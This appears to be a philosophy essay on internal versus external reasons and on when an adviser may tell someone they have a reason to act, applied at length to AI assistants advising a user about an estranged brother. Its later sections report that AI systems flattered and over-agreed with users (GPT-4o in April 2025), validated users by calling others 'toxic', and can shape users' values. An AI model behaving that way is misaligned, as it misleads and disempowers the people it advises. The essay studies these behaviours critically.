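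The speaker may instead be bluffing. They may know of nothing in the husband that supports the claim, but hope that the word "reason" will make him feel irrational. Asarnow (2019), in *Internal Reasons and the Boy Who Cried Wolf*, notes that internalists accuse Owen Wingrave's family of bluffing or browbeating him. The accusation is unfair to anyone who sincerely believes in external reasons, because they are not pretending, even if Williams is right and they are mistaken.

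Or the speaker may really be criticising the husband, and would do better to call him cruel. Williams allowed such criticism, and Miranda Fricker points out in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance* (2010) that on his view the wife may also resent and blame her husband. Parfit thought these criticisms become much weaker once we admit that the husband has no reason to change. But the husband's cruelty matters mainly because of what it does to his wife, and she is no better off if he has a reason he ignores. Other people also have reason to help her, whatever he cares about.

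Finally, a speaker may tell someone that they have a reason partly in the hope that hearing it will help make it true. When a small boy clutches his toy train and his mother tells him, "In this family we share," she is wrong about him at that moment. But she is treating him as a boy who shares, and he may become one partly because she does. Williams called blame that works this way "proleptic", meaning anticipatory, and a claim that someone has a reason can be proleptic in the same sense.

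A speaker may be doing several of these things at once without knowing it. When the husband says "I don't care", the speaker ought to work out which of them they are doing, because his reply is evidence against a prediction and challenges a bluff, but does not rebut the charge of cruelty.

### "If I were you"

One internalist argument starts from how we give advice. Williams noticed that when we say "If I were you", we take up the other person's view of the situation. We may then be able to show them that they have more reason to do something than they thought, or less. Manne calls this reasoning *with* someone. She borrows a contrast from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, between engaging with a person and managing them, as we might manage a drunk. On her view, we stop reasoning with the husband if we urge him to do something we know he could never come to want.

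Asarnow sets out the argument in steps, which in plain words are:

1. If someone has a reason to do something, it is appropriate to suggest it when we reason with them from their own point of view.
2. It is appropriate to suggest it only if they could decide to do it from that point of view.
3. What they could decide to do depends partly on their goals and values.
4. Anything they could decide to do in this way would therefore serve their goals and values somehow.
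5. So if someone has a reason to do something, doing it would serve their goals and values somehow.

The internalist adds that the best explanation of this is that facts about people's reasons *are* facts about what would serve their goals and values. Unlike Williams's 1979 argument, this one does not rely on a disputed theory of how reasons explain actions. It seems to rely only on some ordinary ideas about advice.

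### The boy who cried wolf

Asarnow's objection uses Aesop's fable about a shepherd boy who raises so many false alarms that the villagers ignore him when a wolf comes. Suppose the villagers also know that wolves are rare at that time of year, and that going to look would be a considerable burden. Given what they believe, it would be foolish to go. Do they have a reason to go?

Williams and Manne would want to say that the villagers have a reason to check on their sheep, because there is a wolf and the villagers care about the sheep. But Asarnow argues that this suggestion has every feature Williams and Manne find objectionable in the Wingraves' demand that Owen enlist. The villagers could not rationally decide to go. We can say that it would be better if they went, just as the Wingraves can say that it would be better if Owen enlisted. And anyone who kept insisting without offering new evidence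 would be browbeating them. If these features show that Owen has no reason to enlist, they should also show that the villagers have no reason to check on their sheep.

Internalists could accept this and say that reasons depend on a person's actual beliefs as well as their values. But then the man who mistakes petrol for gin would have a reason to drink the petrol. Internalists need to explain why an adviser may correct someone's factual beliefs but not their evaluative ones.

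One difference is that the villagers want their sheep to live, whereas Owen wants nothing that the army offers. Asarnow replies that enlisting would serve one of Owen's desires, since it would end the quarrel with his family. But this doesn't fit Williams's version of the story, in which all of Owen's desires lead away from the army. The difference is therefore real, but it doesn't answer Asarnow's question, because it explains only why the villagers have a reason to go once we have corrected their belief about the wolf, not why we may correct it.

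Internalists might reply that advisers may correct any error, and that the villagers are making one while Owen is not. But Williams and Manne both accept that evaluative beliefs can be false. If the husband thinks there is nothing wrong with bullying his wife, advisers may correct that error too, and he may then have a reason to stop after all. Internalists could say instead that advisers correct only beliefs that people need to predict what will happen. Asarnow points out that evaluative beliefs can also help with prediction. If we know that unjust regimes usually collapse, a regime's injustice is evidence that it will not last.

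Another reply is that we could show the villagers the wolf, but there is nothing we could show Owen. This reply works only if enough evidence would always make it rational for people to give up their false factual beliefs, which Asarnow doubts. On a standard Bayesian account, people hold beliefs with different degrees of confidence and revise them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in, so someone who is completely certain of a falsehood can never revise it. People may also disagree about how to weigh evidence, for example about how many cases justify a generalisation, and these disagreements are partly about values. If rational people can disagree for ever about how to treat a wife, it is hard to see why they could not do the same about how to weigh evidence.

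The reply also assumes that evidence changes people's values only by changing their factual beliefs, and Asarnow finds little to support this. His doubts do not affect most everyday advice, since nearly any villager who saw the wolf would believe it was there. But internalists wanted to explain what reasons *are*, so they cannot rely on how most people respond.

Internalists might also appeal to Korsgaard's idea that our reasons depend on our conceptions of who we are. They could argue that we can correct Owen's factual beliefs and still be advising Owen, but not if we replace his values. Asarnow thinks this reply is the weakest, because factual beliefs also contribute to people's sense of who they are. For example, a man may build his life around the mistaken belief that he is a child's biological father.

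Asarnow concludes that the "if I were you" argument needs controversial theories after all. He seems right about the argument as it stands, but internalists may have more options than he allows. He holds that if advisers could correct evaluative beliefs, the result would be internalism in name only. But suppose the husband wants to be a good husband and falsely believes that good husbands demand obedience. If we correct that belief, he has a reason to change, but only because he wants to be a good husband. By contrast, the man who says he doesn't care may agree with everything we say about his cruelty and remain unmoved. Internalists could therefore let advisers correct evaluative beliefs too and still hold that a person's reasons depend on what they care about.

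This would make it easier for advisers to present their own values as corrections. Owen's family, the Wingraves, would gladly correct his beliefs about honour. The villagers can check for the wolf by walking up the hill, but Owen has no comparable way to check what his family tells him about honour. An adviser who tries to correct someone's values should therefore give them an argument and expect them to argue back.

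### Copying an ideal self or taking its advice

Manne's adviser is an imaginary person who is as wise and well informed as a human being can be. Other internalists imagine an ideal version of the person who needs the advice. Smith distinguished two ways of using such an ideal self. We can treat it as an example to copy, so that people have reason to do whatever their ideal selves would do, or as an adviser, so that people have reason to do whatever their ideal selves would want their actual selves to do.

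Smith illustrated the difference with a squash player who has just lost badly. The player's ideal self would walk over and shake the winner's hand. But the real player is so angry that if he got that close, he would hit the winner with his racket. His ideal self would therefore advise him to leave the court rather than shake hands, and that is clearly what he has reason to do.

Robert Johnson objected in 1999 that accounts that explain reasons by what people would want under better conditions tend to overlook how those conditions affect the reasons (quoted in Hyun 2015, *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*). Some reasons exist only because we are not ideal. The man with the bottle of petrol has a reason to find out what is in it, but he would not want to find out if he already knew. So if he has reason to do only what his fully informed self would do, he has no reason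 to check the bottle.

Taking his informed self's advice works better here than copying that self, because the informed self would certainly want him to check. But an ideal self can give advice that the real person could never act on, and the more the ideal self differs from him, the less clear it is that the advice reflects *his* motivations. Improving the insensitive Archie raised the same difficulty.

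Hyun argues that Manne's view has a similar problem, because a conversation with her ideal adviser could itself remove a reason. He describes a woman who gets lonely if she goes long enough without talking to anyone, but who needs weeks to recover from any conversation. She is lonely now and an old friend is in town, so she has an excellent reason to call. But if she discussed it with the ideal adviser first, that conversation would be all the company she could bear, and she would no longer want to call.

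Manne had suggested handling such cases by considering shorter conversations. For example, an adviser could ask the man with the bottle whether he would like to know what is in it, and say nothing more. Hyun stipulates that even the shortest conversation exhausts the lonely woman. His example therefore seems to refute Manne's account as she states it, though she might revise the account by asking what an adviser could say if talking had no side effects.

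Telling someone that they have a reason can change what they want. If an adviser tells Mara that she has a reason to call her brother, she may want to call him less, because calling would now feel like giving in. So even if the adviser was right about her beforehand, saying so could make the claim false.

### Blame that invites and warns

Telling someone they have a reason can also help to create it, as Williams thought happens in proleptic blame. Many people want the respect of those they respect, so being blamed by such a person may give them a reason they lacked, or at least show them one they had failed to see.

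In *What's the Point of Blame?*, Fricker (2014) thinks that the point of telling people they have done wrong is to make them feel remorse, so that they see what they did more as you see it. Suppose your neighbours promise to look after your dog for a weekend but don't walk him, and you tell them, with some heat, that they have neglected him. It isn't enough for them to be sorry only because you will no longer water their plants. If they already accept that they should have walked the dog, you are reminding them of a reason. If they don't, you are treating them as though they did, which may get them to think again if they want your respect.

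*Working out how Blame works* (2026) is sceptical of such accounts because philosophers have left the idea of blame's "function" vague. Until they make it more precise, we cannot tell how blame's effects bear on whether it is justified. Fricker does not think blame is justified whenever it works. She describes a religious patriarch who blames his daughter for wanting an education. If the daughter cares what he thinks, his blame may change her motivations and so make her help to oppress herself.

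Tsai (2017) raises a related worry in *Respect and the Efficacy of Blame*, arguing that blame begins to resemble manipulation or coercion when it succeeds in changing a person whose moral outlook is very different from the blamer's. Someone who already cares about the wrong they have done may need only a reminder, but someone who cares only about other people's opinions will respond only to those opinions.

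Bagley thinks that an appeal to the wish for respect misses what matters most in blame. For example, a student may wear the school colours because the star of the football team would be disappointed if he didn't. He responds to someone's expectations without seeing any merit in them. Bagley also poses a dilemma for Fricker. If the neighbours could already reach the reason by sound deliberation, their wish for your respect only gives them an incentive to deliberate, as a promise of ice cream might. If they could not, your blame changes them as a bump on the head might.

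Fricker has a fair answer to the first half of this. Unlike ice cream, your anger shows the neighbours how serious the neglect was, and it may get them to picture the dog waiting at the door. So the wish for respect can lead people to attend to the right things.

Bagley's account starts from a puzzle about anger. If the person we blame would agree with us after thinking soundly, they have only made a mistake, and hostility seems unnecessary. But if nothing they care about could lead them to agree, trying to reach them seems pointless. Bagley answers that many people are in neither position, because their values are too vague to settle what they would conclude.

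He illustrates this with Margaret's anger in *Howards End*, when Henry Wilcox will not let her sister Helen stay the night. She seizes his hands and tells him that he *shall* see the connection between Helen's affair and his own. She only wants him to say to himself, "What Helen has done, I've done." She does not ask him to repent, because she thinks men like him hide behind repentance. Henry accuses her of blackmail instead. She lets go of his hands, and the next time they meet she tells him that she is leaving.

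On Bagley's reading, Margaret is demanding that Henry think about his refusal in a particular way, and she hopes that he can, but she is not predicting what he will conclude. By blaming him, she invites him to share her view of what he has done, which he could still come to do. She also warns him that if he decides against her, he will have settled what kind of man he is. She stops being angry once he has decided. Bagley thinks that someone who kept pleading with him after that would be giving him a kind of power over them.

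This also helps to answer Parfit, who thought that internal reason claims were unimportant because they merely predict what people would choose. An invitation to think again doesn't predict what the person will choose, but it does presuppose that they could come to agree through sound deliberation. It would therefore make no sense to invite a husband whose motivations offer nothing to appeal to. On Fricker's reading, Williams allowed the wife to go on blaming such a husband. Bagley is stricter. He would let her protest, complain to others or feel contempt, but he thinks it inappropriate for her to keep seeking the husband's recognition.

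### When a proleptic claim is honest

If the husband had no reason to be kind, it seems dishonest to try to improve him by telling him that he had one. According to Tsai, Williams thought that blame often rests on this kind of fiction, but that the fiction is useful because it helps bring people into a moral community.

Bagley tries to avoid the fiction. He thinks that whether the person we blame had a reason may depend on how they respond. But it is odd that Henry's answer to Margaret's blame could settle what he had reason to do a moment earlier, when he refused her. If his values were vague then, it would be more accurate to say that he could have seen a reason to let the sisters stay. Advice is easier to give honestly than blame, because it concerns something the person has not yet done. Mara's adviser does not have to say that she was wrong not to call last year.

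Even so, when the adviser says "you have a reason to call him," Mara may well think the adviser has noticed something about her that she missed. If the adviser only meant to encourage her, she may come to believe that she has secretly wanted to see her brother for years. The small boy with the train is less likely to be misled in this way, because he knows he doesn't want to share it.

A useful test is whether the speaker could explain what they were doing and still have it work. Margaret could, because Henry could think about what he had done while knowing that she wanted him to. An adviser could likewise say to Mara, "I'm not sure this matters to you now, but I hope it will when you think about it." A friend who relies on the husband's wish for respect can also be honest by telling him, "I think less of you when you speak to her like that." This may give him a reason to stop, and the friend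 isn't pretending that the reason is concern for his wife. But a claim that works only because the hearer misunderstands it is manipulative, even if the result is good.

Williams once suggested that the ethics of persuasion might help to define sound deliberation. In a passage Bagley quotes, he considers a truthful adviser who answers from their best understanding of the person's wants and interests. If such an adviser could lead someone to a conclusion, that conclusion may express reasons the person already had. This would help with Cohon's problem of how to distinguish deliberation from being carried away by rhetoric. Williams did not work the idea out, and it doesn't settle every case, because a truthful, well-meaning adviser can still choose which truths to mention.

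### When a speaker is entitled to say it

These philosophers' arguments support some conditions for advisers, though none of them lists rules. The most basic condition is that the speaker should know the person. We can nearly always imagine some route from someone's motivations to an action, so the speaker needs evidence that the person cares about something that leads there. A friend who has seen the husband sit up with his sick wife has such evidence, unlike a stranger who thinks that all husbands love their wives deep down.

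It is often better to mention the consideration than to tell someone they have a reason. In version A, the adviser can tell Mara that her brother was in hospital on the day of the funeral. If this matters to her, she will see the reason for herself. If it doesn't, the adviser has learned something about her without claiming to know her better than she does. Mentioning the consideration also helps when someone has heard so many false claims about their reasons that they may not believe a true one.

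The speaker should also be ready to hear an answer and to change their mind. Fricker insists that blame opens an exchange which the blamer may lose. If I call a friend disloyal for disagreeing with me in public, she may persuade me that I am being pompous. If an adviser treats each of Mara's refusals as further proof that she is hiding her feelings, nothing she says can count as an answer. Once she has listened and thought about it, repeating the claim only puts pressure on her. Even a speaker who is willing to listen may not hear the truth from someone who is afraid to disagree, as the patriarch's daughter might be.

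Finally, the speaker should be open about whether they are predicting or inviting. In version B, an adviser who knows Mara well might predict, "I think you'd be glad you had called." In version C, if her priorities are still unsettled, an invitation is more suitable, such as "Would you think about what you owe your family?" In version D, neither is appropriate once the adviser knows that nothing she cares about would lead her to call. The adviser can still tell her that her brother is lonely, or even that she is being hard on him. An adviser who believes in external reasons may add that she has a reason to call, but should make clear that this is a judgment about what response her brother's loneliness warrants, not a claim about what she wants.

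## When the speaker is an AI system

People increasingly ask AI systems for advice about friendships and relationships, so the assistant Mara talks to could well be an AI system. If so, the company that built it has to decide how far the system should look past what she says she wants.

### Fred and the two boxes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, discussed this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), long before such assistants existed. He imagined a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, and thought that simply handing him box A would not help him. So far, Fred is like the man who mistook petrol for gin, and needs only a factual correction.

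Yudkowsky went much further, suggesting that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. Knowing more is factual correction again, and thinking faster includes thinking more cleverly. Becoming more like the people we wish we were can change our aims, but Yudkowsky wanted the change to start from a person's own wishes. In another of his examples, Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says he has to stop Steve hurting people, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. If Fred would be horrified by his plan once he hated Steve less, Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

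Williams refused to build kindness into sound deliberation, because not everyone wants to be kind. Yudkowsky could agree, since he appeals only to Fred's own hope of becoming less hateful. He also thought we should ask whether Fred wants a particular desire to count before we extrapolate from it, so Mara's distrust of her own nostalgia would matter from the start. Imagination is not on his list, though anyone who thought about their life long enough would presumably use it.

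Yudkowsky measured how far an extrapolation goes by how hard it would be to explain to the person. Fred would agree about the diamond as soon as someone told him where it was. He might need years of education and argument to agree about other things, and some conclusions of a distant future Fred would be incomprehensible to him. Yudkowsky thought that a helpful human friend should go no further than Fred would readily agree to, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his answer.

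He did not apply the same limit to a superintelligence, which he imagined might work from a complete readout of Fred's brain. But an assistant that has only Mara's messages is much more like the friend, so the friend's limit seems right for it. Yudkowsky also held that as an extrapolation becomes more remote, we should lose confidence in "do this" much faster than in "don't do that". This rule applies to an assistant too, which would then need less evidence to warn Mara against sending her brother a furious letter than to urge her to call him.

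### What a user would think with more time

More recent proposals are less ambitious. In *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that many people want AI that reasons as they would with enough time and information. More information corrects factual mistakes, and more time lets people weigh one aim against another. More time might also let them use their imagination, but Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues do not specifically ask for that.

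They surveyed 150 people in the United States about three imaginary AI systems, all equally accurate. One could not explain its reasoning, one explained reasoning that might seem foreign, and one reasoned as "a thoughtful, informed person" would. A clear majority preferred the third in 5 of 16 areas, including advice on moral dilemmas. This does not show that people want an AI to reason from *their* values, since Owen's grandfather might also pass for a thoughtful, informed person. Answers to another question came closer to showing this, though it concerned self-driving cars and the allocation of kidneys, which are not much like deciding whether to call a brother. More than a quarter of the participants thought it essential that an AI decide these matters as they would with enough time and information, and another quarter thought it very desirable.

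Keswani and colleagues also mention a doctor who might want an AI to allocate kidneys as she would when calm and rested. This standard is sensible for allocating kidneys, but in Mara's case it may favour quiet from the start.

They also note that researchers often model people as if they weighted each consideration and added up the results. But when other researchers interviewed people about their decisions, many of those people turned out to use rules with thresholds. Mara may think, for instance, that a relative in serious trouble always gets a call and that otherwise she is entitled to her quiet. An assistant that gave her loyalty a weight of 0.4 would misunderstand her, even if it predicted most of what she did.

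### OpenAI's published rules

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The 2024 version included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. That rule would make it hard for a model to tell Mara about a reason she does not feel. A later version, which OpenAI introduced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, was less restrictive. Under it, models should help users "make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda.

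OpenAI revised the Spec again in October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, said that models must understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions, so that they can use good judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage that matters most for Mara. OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, to consequences they have overlooked, or to a chance to think more carefully. For example, a user might regret an angry email, or see that a harder choice "better serves their deeper commitments". The model may raise such points when appropriate, but it should not treat its prediction of what someone might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately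 decides what someone 'really' wants".

The passage covers factual correction and, in its remark about deeper commitments, reordering. Overlooked consequences might include things Mara knows but has never pictured, though OpenAI does not mention vividness there. The rule about predictions fits Williams's view well, since Mara may have an internal reason without having concluded anything. So the assistant can tell her that she may have a reason to call and still leave the decision to her. If it wrote to her brother based on its own prediction, it would be making the decision for her.

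Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version covers how earlier conversations and saved memories should inform a model's understanding of what a user wants. The new version also aims to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. These aims can conflict, because the more an assistant remembers about Mara, the better it will guess what she wants, and the more she may be tempted to let it guess instead of deciding for herself.

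Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution Anthropic has written for its model Claude, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. The research organisation Forethought has drafted text that could go into either kind of document. *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* describes the AI as "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker", which should often ask clarifying questions before it gives advice. That suits Mara's case, because she could answer many of the questions on which her reasons depend.

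These documents set out what their writers hope for. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) gives an example from April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily, even though the Spec already discouraged this.

### Whose reasons people want to hear

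An adviser can agree with Mara's decision but not her reasons, or share her reasons but reach a different conclusion. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) investigates which kind of agreement people want from an AI.

The researchers recruited 121 people in Britain and the United States, who filled in a standard questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas. In one, a person has to choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. If a participant's answers put kindness to friends above achievement, one AI adviser told her to go to the party because her friend would feel cared for. Another told her to go because it would be good for her reputation. A third told her to stay at home because she would be a better friend in the long run if she did not overextend herself. Participants chose which adviser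 they would want to ask about a decision like this.

In 40 per cent of cases, participants chose the adviser that shared their values but recommended the option those values did not favour. They chose the adviser that matched both their values and the favoured decision 31 per cent of the time, and the one that matched only the decision 29 per cent of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people may like hearing an alternative when it rests on what they already care about.

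There is a simpler explanation, which would be less encouraging for anyone who hopes that an AI can point out unfelt reasons. Only one of the three advisers recommended the other option. If participants ignored the advisers' reasons and preferred that option 40 per cent of the time, the results would look much the same, with the remaining choices split about evenly between the two advisers that agreed on the decision. Those two differed only in their reasons, and participants showed no clear preference between them. The researchers also inferred from the questionnaire which decision a person's values favoured, so some participants may have chosen the "opposing" adviser because they agreed with it. A fourth adviser, recommending the other option for reasons the participant did not share, would have helped to separate these explanations. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured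 which adviser people chose, not whether anyone reconsidered a decision.

Their other main result is easier to interpret. When participants imagined new tasks, they could choose one of the same advisers or none. They chose none 12 per cent of the time when the adviser would only be consulted, 27 per cent when it would draft a message, and 38 per cent when it would act for them. So someone who would happily discuss her brother with an AI may not want it to write to him. People with stronger priorities, as measured by the questionnaire, were more likely to refuse advice and drafts.

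### Conversations in which users hand over their judgment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), a team led from Anthropic, used AI to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to act against their values. A user who regularly asks the AI whether she is a good person and accepts its answer would count as a moderate case of handing over value judgments, and one who trusts only the AI's ethical guidance would count as a severe case.

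Severe cases of each kind turned up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of harm, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development. These figures are rough. When the researchers checked the AI's ratings against human ones, over 95 per cent fell within one level, but there were only four levels.

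The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case in which a user had clearly ended up with a value judgment that was not their own. As they partly recognise, this offers limited reassurance, because they relied on signs such as regret, which a person has no reason to express if their values have shifted without their noticing. For example, if an assistant persuaded Mara that she had always longed for her brother, the transcript would show a grateful user.

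Sharma and colleagues hold that values are "something that each person must discover for themselves", and that an AI may disempower users by substituting its own judgments for theirs, even if it is meant to help. Williams could accept most of this. But other people can help someone discover their values, and an assistant can tell Mara what follows from her own values without replacing them. It does replace them if it is wrong about what she values and she believes it.

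The study also suggests that an assistant may fail Mara by agreeing with her too quickly. When conversations distorted a user's view of reality, the AI was most often validating what the user already believed, and the most common subject was what some other person thought or felt. In some conversations it called people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic". So if Mara says that her brother skipped the funeral because he is selfish, an assistant may agree. A rule against suggesting reasons the user doesn't already feel would not prevent that, and might encourage it. But most of these conversations were with models that companies have since replaced, so the rates may have changed.

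### What an AI speaker cannot see, and what it can cause

An AI assistant knows only what people have typed, said or stored where it can find it, whereas a friend may have seen Mara's life firsthand. If Mara mentions her brother only when she is angry with him, and never on the evenings when she looks at old photographs, her messages are a biased sample of her motivations. The assistant also knows about her brother mainly through her, so it should not tell her that he is lonely or would love to hear from her unless someone has said so.

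The assistant can also write the scene that is supposed to show Mara what she wants. In a few seconds it could describe the kitchen, the kettle and her brother's laugh, or compose a letter from Mara at seventy who is glad she called. The letter would only be a forecast in Mara's voice, and might easily be a flattering one. Its tenderness is no evidence that it is right. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave conversations with more potential for disempowerment higher approval ratings than average, and that a preference model, which companies use in training to predict which answers people will like, sometimes favoured such answers. So training on approval could teach an assistant to write moving scenes whether or not they are accurate.

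A confident claim can also produce the motive it predicts. Suppose the assistant tells Mara that deep down she misses her brother. She begins to notice his name in old messages, calls him after a week, and is pleased that she did. She may always have been disposed to want this, or the assistant may have given her the idea, and the two could feel exactly alike to her. There is some reason for concern, because earlier research cited by Park and colleagues found that AI advice can influence people's moral judgments even when the advice is inconsistent, and that an explanation can make people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not the answer is correct.

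Researchers could test how much an AI assistant changes what users want by telling them what they will want after reflection. The assistant could record its predictions for all users but show them to only half. If the predictions came true far more often among the users who saw them, the assistant would be creating many of the motives it claimed to detect. In ordinary use, it can reduce the problem by asking users what they think before offering its own view.

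Asking the assistant to explain itself will not always help Mara. A friend who says "I think you miss him" can usually tell her why, but Keswani and colleagues cite findings that the reasoning a language model writes out often differs from the process that produced its answer. Mara is safer relying on evidence she can check, such as a message she wrote in March, than on the assistant's account of its own thinking.

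Finally, one system speaks to many people. Suppose ten thousand people a week tell the same assistant about an estranged brother or sister, and seven in ten of them have a reason to get in touch. If it told all of them that they had one, it would be wrong about three thousand people every week, always in the same direction. Friends make mistakes too, but one person's friends may push for a reconciliation while another's advise against it. If the assistant knew nothing about Mara, the seven-in-ten figure would be some evidence about her, but anything it knows about her in particular should count for much more.

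*Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a related reason for caution. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". What estranged family members owe each other is a smaller question, but the same company would be giving its answer to all those families.

### What an AI may do better than a friend

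An AI assistant also has some advantages. It can read years of correspondence and notice that a date in a cousin's email was the date of the funeral. It doesn't get tired of the subject. Unlike the people who told Owen Wingrave that he had a reason to enlist, it has no inheritance to withhold and no family honour to defend. The company behind it does have commercial interests, however. Mara may find it easier to tell the assistant something shameful than to tell an aunt who will repeat it.

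An AI system can be even-handed in a way people rarely are. We have seen that a wish is better evidence of a reason if the person has also pictured the alternative. Few friends would describe the reunion to Mara and then spend as long describing the quiet Sunday she would give up for it. An assistant can describe both at equal length, then repeat the comparison with a reunion that goes badly. This is close to what Sharma and colleagues describe as a conversation with no potential to distort someone's value judgments, in which the AI helps the user clarify their own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgment.

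These advantages mostly concern facts and ways of looking at the situation. They do much less to help an assistant understand what Mara cares about. An assistant is therefore usually in a better position to help her deliberate than to tell her where her deliberation will end.

### Mara's four versions

We stipulated what would happen in each version if Mara thought further. Given that, the three kinds of view imply the following about the sentence "you have a reason to call him":

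| Version | Williams | Street | An externalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: she lacks a fact | True, since she would want to call if she knew it | True if the fact bears on something she already values | True if having blamed him unfairly counts in favour of calling |
| B: she has not pictured the meeting | True if the picture is accurate and she still wants to call after picturing the other side | True if she already values what the meeting would offer | True if the meeting would be worth having |
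| C: she would put loyalty first | True if her loyalty extends to him | True if her loyalty requires the call | True if what she owes him favours calling, however she ranks her aims |
| D: nothing leads to the call | False | False | Possibly true |

Mara says the same things in all four versions, so the assistant cannot tell from her words which row applies. If she seems willing to talk about it, the assistant should begin by asking, "What happened between you?" The question does not commit the assistant to a view, and her answer may reveal a false belief, a loyalty, or a good reason to stay away.

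In version A, suppose Mara has let the assistant search her email and it finds the cousin's message about the hospital. It can tell her that her brother was in hospital that day and show her the message. It should not assert this if it has only guessed that he must have had some excuse. Before she responds, it can add, "If you've been angry because you thought he chose to stay away, this may be a reason to call." Williams would accept that, and so would Street if Mara's anger shows that she values relatives turning up for each other. An externalist may think that she owes her brother a call because she misjudged him. If Mara then says that the news changes everything, the assistant can drop the "may".

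In Version B, the assistant should invite Mara to imagine meeting her brother. It seldom knows enough to predict, as a close friend might, that she would be glad she had called. It could ask, "Would you like to think through what seeing him might be like?" It would do better to let Mara describe the meeting, because she knows her brother's voice and the assistant would have to invent one. It can then ask what she has left out, such as the drive home or the next call he would expect. If she finds that she wants the meeting, the assistant can say that this looks like a reason to call, and Williams would agree if what she imagined is accurate. For Street, the assistant would also have to ask whether a good meeting would matter to her. An externalist could say that a renewed friendship is worth having whatever Mara answers, but the assistant would need to know something about her brother before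 it could truthfully say so.

In version C, the assistant may have noticed that Mara regularly visits her aunt and gave up a flat for her cousin. It can truthfully report this pattern, but it has to ask whether her loyalty includes her brother, because the pattern doesn't settle that. If she says it does, the assistant can assert that she has *some* reason to get in touch. Williams and Street would both agree, although Street's rule about necessary means does not favour calling over writing. The assistant can't tell whether she has *most* reason to get in touch, because it has no scale on which to compare her loyalty with her quiet. Simulating a month of her reflection would not help, because the result could depend on where the simulation had her spend the month. The assistant can invite her to think about which matters more, and should accept either answer. An externalist could hold that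 Mara ranks her aims wrongly. The assistant might present the case for that view, but it should also present the case against it.

The assistant can never be certain that it is in version D, but it should act as if it is when she still says no after getting the facts, picturing the meeting and considering her priorities. On Williams's and Street's views, the assistant then has no evidence left that could support telling her she has a reason to call. Yudkowsky's rule for friends gives the same result.

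An externalist may think Mara has a reason even so. If her brother has written to say he is lonely, the assistant can tell her that, and can add that some people believe siblings owe each other a reply in such circumstances, whatever they feel. It could ask whether she agrees, but it should not assert as plain fact that she has a reason. That claim depends on a theory philosophers still dispute, and one company's system would be making it to thousands of families it knows very little about. Some of those brothers will have been violent, and people do not always mention that to an assistant. So if Mara says she has thought about it and would rather leave it there, the assistant should help her with whatever she came to ask.
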